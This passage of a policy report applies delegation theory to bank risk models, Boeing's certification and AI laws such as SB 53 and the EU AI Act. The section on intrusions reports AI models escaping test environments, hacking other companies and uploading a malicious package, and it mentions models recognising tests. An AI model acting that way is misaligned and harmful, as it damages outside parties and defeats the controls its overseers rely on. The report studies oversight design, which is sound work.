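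More recent data suggest that banks no longer underestimate defaults on average. In *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (2026), Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues compared EU banks' estimates with actual defaults between 2017 and 2024. The estimates averaged about 1.5 times the default rate, but at the tenth percentile of banks they were only about half of it. Depending on the statistical test, between 3% and 16.7% of lending to small and medium-sized companies was in groups where the estimates were too low. Correcting those estimates would lower banks' main capital ratio by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

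The contrast with Germany between 2008 and 2012 is striking, but the samples differ. Banks' estimates should also exceed the default rate in good years, because they are supposed to reflect a long-run average. The data cannot separate the effects of closer checking from those of the coming floor. Still, they fit the view that a bias shrinks when supervisors can compare thousands of predictions with outcomes every year and require corrections.

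### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that the design meets safety standards. The agency has never had enough engineers to make every finding itself, and the law allows it to delegate. Since 2009 Boeing has held an "organization designation authorization", under which a unit of its employees examines designs and makes findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA. For each project, the FAA decides which findings to keep for itself.

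The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process. Its new software function, MCAS, could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it repeatedly before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so its staff could not judge the function as a whole. During development, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the aircraft's tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 and operate at lower speeds. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew of this change, but key certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general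 that they did not.

A House of Representatives committee examined the conflict of interest in its final report of September 2020. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so the company had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, compared with the usual assumption of four seconds or less, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported some undue pressure.

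Delegation does not explain all of the failures. The FAA had kept the decision on pilot training, but it relied on information from Boeing that it could not check. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the officials who made that decision. The FAA also made a serious error with good information. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash happened before the repair was ready.

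### Narrowing the delegation and partly restoring it

Congress tightened the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the employees who act for it inside a manufacturer, and managers who interfere with them can be fined. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must review their assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features. These measures address both concealment by the firm and pressure on the employees who act for the FAA, although Boeing still pays its own. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised these employees' unit, making retaliation harder but still possible.

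The FAA separately took back a more routine task, the final inspection that allows each finished aircraft to fly. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and the FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month.

The FAA has since returned some of the authority to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the company's general authorisation for three years. Since the end of September 2025, Boeing and the FAA have issued the final certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. In October the FAA raised the production limit to 42 a month.

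The order in which the FAA restored these powers fits the theory. Finished aircraft need checking against their approved design more than once a day on average, and an inspector can often do this by looking. Alternating weeks with Boeing also gives the agency a regular sample of its own findings to compare with the company's. The safety of a new design needs assessing less often and is harder to verify, and the 2020 law still limits how much of that work the FAA can delegate.

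### Factories that planned their own reductions

Planning rules for pollution have a better record. In the early 1990s, fourteen American states required factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals. Factories had to study their own processes and set goals, but the laws generally did not specify what to change or require factories to carry out their plans.

Lori Bennear compared factories in these states with similar ones elsewhere. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that, in an early version of her results, factories subject to planning rules reduced their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable ones. Her 2007 article, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, used data on about 31,000 factories and found that planning rules lowered releases by about 30%, though the effect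 faded after about six years.

A firm may act on a plan that it need not carry out because doing so saves money. Coglianese and Nash suggest that some ways of reducing pollution do this, but that managers don't look for them because they don't expect the savings to be worth the time. Once the law has made them search, they have every reason to use what they find. The bias in such cases is small, and the main obstacle is inattention. This would also explain why the effect faded, since a factory runs out of cheap improvements.

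The evidence is limited because states chose whether to adopt these laws, so those that did may have differed in other ways, such as how strictly they enforced their other rules. The factories also reported their own releases, and a pound of one chemical may be far more harmful than a pound of another. Weaker comparisons can mislead. For example, about 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998 and could show large improvements since 1992, but many of those improvements happened before the programme began.

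Coglianese and Nash summarise a conference whose participants doubted that planning alone would ever persuade a firm to make a large investment or change its business. If a plan reveals a safeguard that costs the firm more than it saves, the firm has no reason to adopt it. Planning rules therefore seem to work best on the part of a problem where the regulator and the firm already agree.

### Discretion for inspectors

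An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the value of discretion more precisely, but it concerned public officials. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports on 960 factories. The researchers, whose audit reform made auditors in Gujarat more truthful, worked with the state's pollution regulator to roughly double the number of inspections at a randomly chosen group of these factories. They also chose at random which factories in the group would receive the extra visits.

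The extra inspections barely improved compliance. They uncovered fewer extreme violations than the visits officials chose themselves, because the officials used what they knew to target the dirtiest factories. The researchers then fitted a model to the results to estimate the effects of other policies, and found that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random, even though the officials' information was poor.

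Here a rigid rule did worse than discretion, as the theory predicts when an agent has useful knowledge and a small bias. The inspectors did not profit from pollution. The figure of three depends on the model, since the experiment never directly compared equal numbers of the two kinds of inspection. The result supports letting a regulator's own staff use their judgement, but it provides very little evidence on whether to give factories the same freedom.

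### How far the cases carry over to rare catastrophes

| Case | Conflict of interest | What outsiders could check | When errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank risk models | Large, especially for weak banks | Default rates across many loans | Each year, but only if someone pooled the data |
| Certification of the 737 MAX | Large where a finding threatened sales | Little, because Boeing held key tests | After 17 months of service, in a crash |
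| Pollution planning | Small for changes that save money | Yearly reports of releases | Within a year or so |
| Inspections in Gujarat | Small, as officials did not profit | Measured pollution | At the next inspection |

The comparison is rough because no study measures the bias on the scale from 0 to 1, but delegation went best where the conflict of interest was small. Frequent feedback helped but was not enough by itself. German banks understated risk for years while the evidence accumulated in a central bank's records.

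Feedback on rare disasters is far slower than feedback on loan defaults. Suppose a bank has 10,000 borrowers and estimates that 1% will default each year, when the true figure is 1.5%. A supervisor would see about 150 defaults in a year instead of 100, which is very unlikely to be chance unless a recession has hit many borrowers at once. Suppose instead that a firm claims its technology has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in any year. To confirm this with 95% confidence from experience alone, a regulator would need about 3,000 years of operation without a disaster, perhaps from 100 similar systems over 30 years, and a new technology would have changed many times before then.

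The Basel rules on bank capital partly address the problem of relying on firms' estimates that nobody can check. Their formula aims to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand, and nobody has the data to test whether it does. The Basel Committee let banks estimate how often individual borrowers default, which can be checked against experience. The Committee itself set the part of the formula for how likely borrowers are to default together, which largely determines the size of a rare crisis. Other regulators could also let firms make the estimates that frequent evidence can test, and set the rest by rule.

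Aviation is the closest of these cases to a catastrophic risk, and the least encouraging. The firm's knowledge was hard to verify, and its errors came to light only through accidents. Regulators learned from the crashes, grounded the aircraft and changed the law. This was possible only because each accident was small enough for the industry to survive and investigate, so the same process offers little protection against irreversible harm.

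The results on pollution planning concern routine releases. American regulators also use planning rules to prevent major accidents at chemical plants, but there is less evidence on whether these rules work. Coglianese and Nash describe an analysis of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 plants. The analysis found that economic conditions, regulation and pressure from local communities all affected accident rates, but it did not isolate the effect of planning. A planning rule may well help a firm find hazards it has overlooked, but there is no comparable evidence that it makes a firm pay for expensive protection against a disaster that will probably never happen.

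## What frontier AI laws leave to developers

The first laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, resemble the planning rules that American states once used for toxic chemicals. A developer must write and publish a safety framework, but it decides how much risk is acceptable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Developers in the United States therefore have wide freedom over their safety processes, but they are much less certain about their releases because the White House has been holding back new models under criteria it has not published.

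### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards they apply, and how they decide whether to release a model. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

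The law doesn't set the thresholds, but it requires the developer to comply with its own framework. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

In the release example, the developer sets its own cap. A developer with a bias of 0.2 could choose a cap it would never reach, and the regulator's average loss would be 0.040, the same as with no cap, instead of 0.029 under the best cap. The duty to comply with the framework could still help if the developer's interests changed. Suppose the developer wrote its framework when its bias was 0.1, and a race with rivals later raised the bias to 0.3. Holding it to the original framework would keep the regulator's loss at 0.01 instead of 0.09. But this works only if an outsider can check the test results and the developer doesn't rewrite the framework first.

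Developers may rewrite their safety commitments. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years. It adds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. ARI campaigns for stricter rules, but the text of SB 53 supports the second claim for California.

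New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the rest close to California's law. The remaining differences are mostly in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

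Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315 (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By August, ARI (2026) counted three states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks. California's law inspired the other two, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer.

### Europe's wider duties and larger fines

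The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because its strictest duties for general-purpose AI begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and Meta declined to sign.

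The code names four risks that every developer must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the developer decides what level of each risk is acceptable. It must not go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, and it must normally send the EU's AI Office a report before release. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

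The Commission can check a developer's claims by demanding documents and running its own evaluations of the model, and it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer has discretion within rather loose bounds, but the Commission can veto its decisions after release.

Penalties differ even more than duties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $600 million.

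Because regulators rarely detect false reports, a fine must be much larger than the developer's gain to deter lying. In the earlier example, a developer gained $50 million by overstating a model's safety, and a regulator that caught one false report in ten needed a penalty above $500 million to deter it. The EU's maximum fine would be enough to deter that company. A single fine in California would be a fiftieth of the gain, too little to deter the lie even if detection were certain. Deterrence there would have to come mostly from lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation.

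### A promise and a veto in Washington

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the staff who oversee models enough power to stop the models from hacking other systems. An independent board committee is to review reports on these controls.

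The Joint Commitment places no legal limits on developers, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the developers' self-policing, arguing that outsiders find it very hard to get into such complex models. In delegation theory, a regulator's ignorance is a reason to defer to a firm only if the firm's bias is small, and an agreement without penalties does not reduce that bias.

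Developers have less freedom over releases. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. According to ARI, by August the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of licensing. It says the president now determines what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access, although Congress never gave him that authority.

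The White House framework for testing frontier models is voluntary on paper. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised it in August but did not release it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

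A company that cannot release a model without the government's consent faces a veto, whatever the framework's official status. In Lubensky and Schmidbauer's model, the regulator never has to refuse, because developers know which requests will succeed and adjust theirs to fit. If the criteria are secret, developers have to guess at them and will sometimes guess wrong, so that a safe model stays off the market or a developer asks for less than it could safely have had. Secret criteria make it harder to tailor an application to the test, but they also prevent outsiders from seeing whether a refusal was about safety. The Center for American Progress fears that the president could use the power to punish his opponents.

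The table compares the regimes for which the terms are clear enough, with the White House's control over releases alongside them.

| Regime | What the developer decides | What binds it | What it must disclose | Who can check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and release | Its own published framework | Framework, report on each new model, serious incidents | State officials, mainly through documents and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
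| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Its own published framework | Framework, and incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Acceptable level of each risk, safeguards and release | Duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Framework and model reports to the AI Office, serious incidents | The Commission, which can test models, and independent evaluators | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal or recall |
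| White House Joint Commitment | Everything, within broad principles | A promise | Results of controls to a committee of its own board | Independent auditors | No legal penalty |
| White House control of releases | How it builds and tests a model | The government's consent | Early access to the model | The government | No release |

### The case for trusting first

The Carnegie report defends California's approach as a response to what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. Under the proposed "trust but verify" approach, the state trusts developers to design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

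Ziosi and colleagues don't regard SB 53 as the final form of regulation. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Since the report, one of its writers has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people have the relevant expertise, but they also give readers some reason to want the same advice from people less connected to the organisations involved.

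Delegation theory supports part of the argument. A regulator that knows very little does less harm by giving the developer a free hand than by imposing a bad rule, provided their interests differ only moderately, and it may learn enough in the meantime to do better later. But the theory also implies that the trust should be temporary. Giving the developer discretion is less useful to a regulator that already knows a lot, so the case for deferring to the developer weakens as verification improves.

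SB 53's provisions for verification are less developed than the rest of the law. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to have its models audited. It must send the state a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or public safety, though it must explain the redactions in general terms. The law also protects whistleblowers, which gives the state another source of information, and penalizes developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

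In 2026 California enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for their independence. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on both. Embedded assessors already do part of this verification inside some companies by private agreement.

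### Intrusions below the reporting threshold

In 2026, AI models broke into other people's computer systems while their developers were testing them. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its Claude models between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal anything.

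Meta and Google had similar cases, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

SB 53's early publicity would lead a reader to expect the law to cover incidents like the Hugging Face hack. When Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill in July 2025, his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* gave "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of incidents a company would have to report. But the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

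The reason lies in the definition that became law. A developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

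A break-in that injures nobody fits none of the first three categories unless the damage is enormous. Under this wording, a developer would not have to report a model that escaped and destroyed $900 million of property if it hurt nobody and did not deceive the developer. Anthropic's cases appear to fall outside the definition for the same reasons as OpenAI's. The reports developers do file are confidential, and the state publishes only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

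So the public learned of these intrusions mainly because companies disclosed them or journalists found them. That is better than no disclosure, but it lets developers decide what to disclose. ARI (2026) complained in a letter to Senate leaders, also signed by consumer and AI safety groups, that companies had not been fully transparent about loss of control over unreleased models. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. Incident reports could not have revealed those concerns, because no incident had happened yet, but protected whistleblowers could have.

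The EU's code covers more kinds of incidents. A developer that signed it must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, even if nobody is injured. The code would probably cover at least the more serious of these intrusions if they involved a model within the Act's scope, although the developer would report them to the AI Office and not to the public.

Small incidents are useful to a regulator, as loan defaults were to bank supervisors, because they are frequent enough to test a firm's claims. Suppose a developer runs a model 100,000 times a year and claims that it escapes its test environment once in 10,000 runs. If the claim is right and the regulator hears of every escape, it should hear of about 10 a year. A count of 25 would be strong evidence that the claim was wrong. If the regulator hears only of catastrophes, it may wait many years to find out, and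 the first report could come too late to help.

Courts may fill some of the gap these laws leave. A class action over the Hugging Face hack accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law on unauthorised computer access. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and noted that it was unclear which laws would apply to harm by its chatbots. This liability doesn't depend on the reporting threshold, but to sue, the victim has to know that an intrusion happened and which developer's model caused it.

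Wiener blames California's rejection of his earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to take reasonable care against critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and later signed the narrower SB 53. Pho reports that Wiener now thinks the state should have kept the original version. The shutdown requirement would have been relevant to the 2026 cases, but it is hard to say whether it would have prevented any of them, since a developer could misconfigure a test environment under either law.

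### Who would have to prove what

Most of the newer proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model, but they assign the burden of proof differently. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would put AI companies under a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Developers, who know more about their models than the government does, would then have to produce the evidence. A developer that withheld it would risk having its model blocked, and developers would have an incentive to find out how safe their models are.

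Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, as The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten. The company had been circulating the bill confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on October 16.

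The burden of proof can matter more than the power to block a release. Suppose a release would bring $1 billion in benefits but might cause $100 billion of harm. Blocking it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1%. If a court took "imminent" to mean more likely than not, the government could not block a model with a 40% chance of causing that harm. The government would also be arguing against the developer, which holds most of the evidence. In practice, this draft would leave developers almost free to decide for themselves, except in an emergency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has continued to press for legislation. At the end of November he published a second essay that set out "five central elements" for it (Parks, 2026, *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*).

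A bipartisan House bill from July also centers on an emergency power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This power is narrower than licensing because the developer could release a model without asking first. It would do little about harm that is already irreversible when the order arrives.

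### Standards that the government would set

Other proposals would change the framework itself. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It grew out of a broader discussion draft, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and rules for licensing independent verifiers. The under secretary would also receive the incident reports.

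In its August blueprint, ARI asks for federal minimum standards that would make published frameworks adequate to the risks. Whether such standards limit a developer's discretion depends on what they require. They would limit it if they set the threshold for biological weapons, for example, but a rule that only requires every framework to contain such a threshold would leave the developer as free as SB 53 does.

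Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) may also carry California's reporting gap into federal law, because its definitions are very close to those in SB 53. It counts a model evading its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk, but it excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Intrusions that do little immediate damage could again go unreported unless Congress or the under secretary widens the definition of a critical safety incident.

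On November 18, Newsom's office published recommendations for stricter rules in California. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and maintain verified procedures for containing a model. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

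Under the baseline standards, the state would set the cap instead of the developer, which is bounded discretion in the ordinary sense. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This second cap is closer to the hard quota that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend for a technology whose dangers nobody can yet estimate well. Their quota is useful because the regulator sets it using its own information, so the state would need to know how far a company's automated research had gone. The recommendations therefore pair the cap with transparency about such research.

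### Hazard levels with fixed safeguards

Of the federal proposals, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), from November, leaves developers the least freedom. It is unsigned and names no sponsor, so it has less standing than a bill. It is separate from the six principles that Senator Maria Cantwell announced in October, despite the similar title of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

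The proposal would treat AI models somewhat like nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would also set the safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards matched the risk. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could be liable for the harm. Existing protections for defence contractors can prevent such liability.

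In delegation theory, this is a set of fixed rules, one for each hazard level. In the release example, suppose officials divide the scale from 0 to 1 into four equal levels, place every model correctly, and order the middle release for its level. The regulator's average loss is then about 0.005, compared with 0.029 under the best cap when the bias is 0.2. These four rules beat the best cap for any bias above about 0.08.

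The plan depends more on the examiners who place each model on the scale than on the scale itself. If a developer with a bias of 0.2 could choose its own level, it would pick the one whose release was closest to what it wanted, and the regulator's average loss would rise to 0.035. That is worse than under the best cap and not much better than if the developer had full discretion. The proposal models the examiners on federal oversight of large banks, a sensible precedent but not a reassuring one, given how long German supervisors overlooked the errors in banks' risk models.

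The table classifies the existing regimes and the proposals by the arrangement each one most resembles.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | Free hand over release, with duties to plan and disclose |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Bounded discretion, with a veto after release |
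| White House Joint Commitment | Voluntary | Free hand |
| White House control of releases | In use, under an unpublished framework | Veto |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Bounded discretion, if the minimum requirements set real limits |
| Senate draft with a duty of care | Draft from September | Veto, with the developer supplying proof |
| House "kill switch" bill | House bill | Veto in emergencies |
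| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Free hand, with a veto that is hard to use |
| California's November recommendations | Not law | Bounded discretion, an emergency veto and a possible quota |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Unsigned proposal | Fixed rule for each hazard level |

These measures could supplement or replace one another. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and OpenAI's June blueprint proposes writing the state laws into a federal one, which the company calls "reverse federalism". The groups behind the September letter want Congress to set a minimum that states may exceed. If a federal law left safety decisions to developers and also overrode state laws, California could not carry out its recommendations, so the clause on state law may affect developers' discretion as much as anything else in the bill. Duball reports that Trump still opposes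 federal legislation, so the states' planning rules and the White House's veto remain in place for now.

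## Whether AI developers meet the conditions for delegation

Most of the laws now in force let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Delegation theory supports this only if the developer knows more than the regulator about the right decision and has a bias that is small compared with the regulator's uncertainty. If the regulator limits the developer's discretion, it must also be able to keep to those limits. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is fairly good on the developer's knowledge, mixed on its bias and poor on the regulator's ability to keep to limits.

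### What developers know

Developers know far more about their models than officials do. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $15 million, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect the public to keep relying on developers to find out how dangerous these systems are, even if outside auditing expands greatly.

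But a developer can know more than the regulator and still be unsure of θ, the most permissive release that is safe. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it said that its models had clearly approached some danger thresholds but that it often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) adds that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

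The developer's information advantage is smaller still when estimating how much harm a model would do, because that depends on things outside the company. A model that helps someone design a pathogen is less dangerous if laboratories refuse suspicious orders and hospitals are prepared. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) describe a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her, and the car's human supervisor was allegedly watching television. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plans might have asked for more testing at night. The reviewer could have done this without understanding the software better than its makers did. Governments may also know more than developers about some threats, especially those from foreign intelligence services.

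The less a developer knows, the less bias a regulator should tolerate. Suppose the developer's information explains only half of the variance in θ, and the rest depends on conditions in society that it can't see. It releases at its best estimate plus its bias b, so the unexplained half of the variance adds to the regulator's loss. Under a fixed rule, all of the variance does. If every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, full discretion then beats the fixed rule only when b is below about 0.204, compared with 0.289 for a developer that knows θ exactly. The threshold falls to 0.144 if the developer's information explains only a quarter of the variance. The regulator should use whatever it knows about the conditions the developer can't see when setting limits, since the developer's choices won't reflect them.

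### How developers have revised their promises

Nobody has measured a developer's bias on the scale from 0 to 1. The best public evidence is probably the history of the safety frameworks, because a company makes a promise before it knows what it will have to give up to keep it, and can rewrite the promise once it knows.

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It now publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding goals and grades its own progress on them.

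Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development partly because of competitors. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

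OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already linked their safeguards to what others did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The two companies made opposite decisions about persuasion that year. OpenAI stopped tracking it under its framework, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own in September.

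Some revisions have added safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying stricter protections to its most capable models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it says its original framework pushed it to develop them. The 2026 version of the framework commits the company to publishing its risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of its roadmap goals in October, almost three months early. The goal was to find ways round its own filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined.

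Critics give more weight to the lost pledge. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any developer's safety commitments as worthless. One commenter in an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what rivals did, and argued that the company could have written that condition down if it had always applied.

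### New information or self-interest

A developer chooses θ + b, so a more permissive policy could mean that it has raised its estimate of θ or that its bias, b, has grown. A developer that never revised its framework would have to keep promises it had learned were mistaken. The reasons a developer gives for a revision can help distinguish the two explanations, but only roughly.

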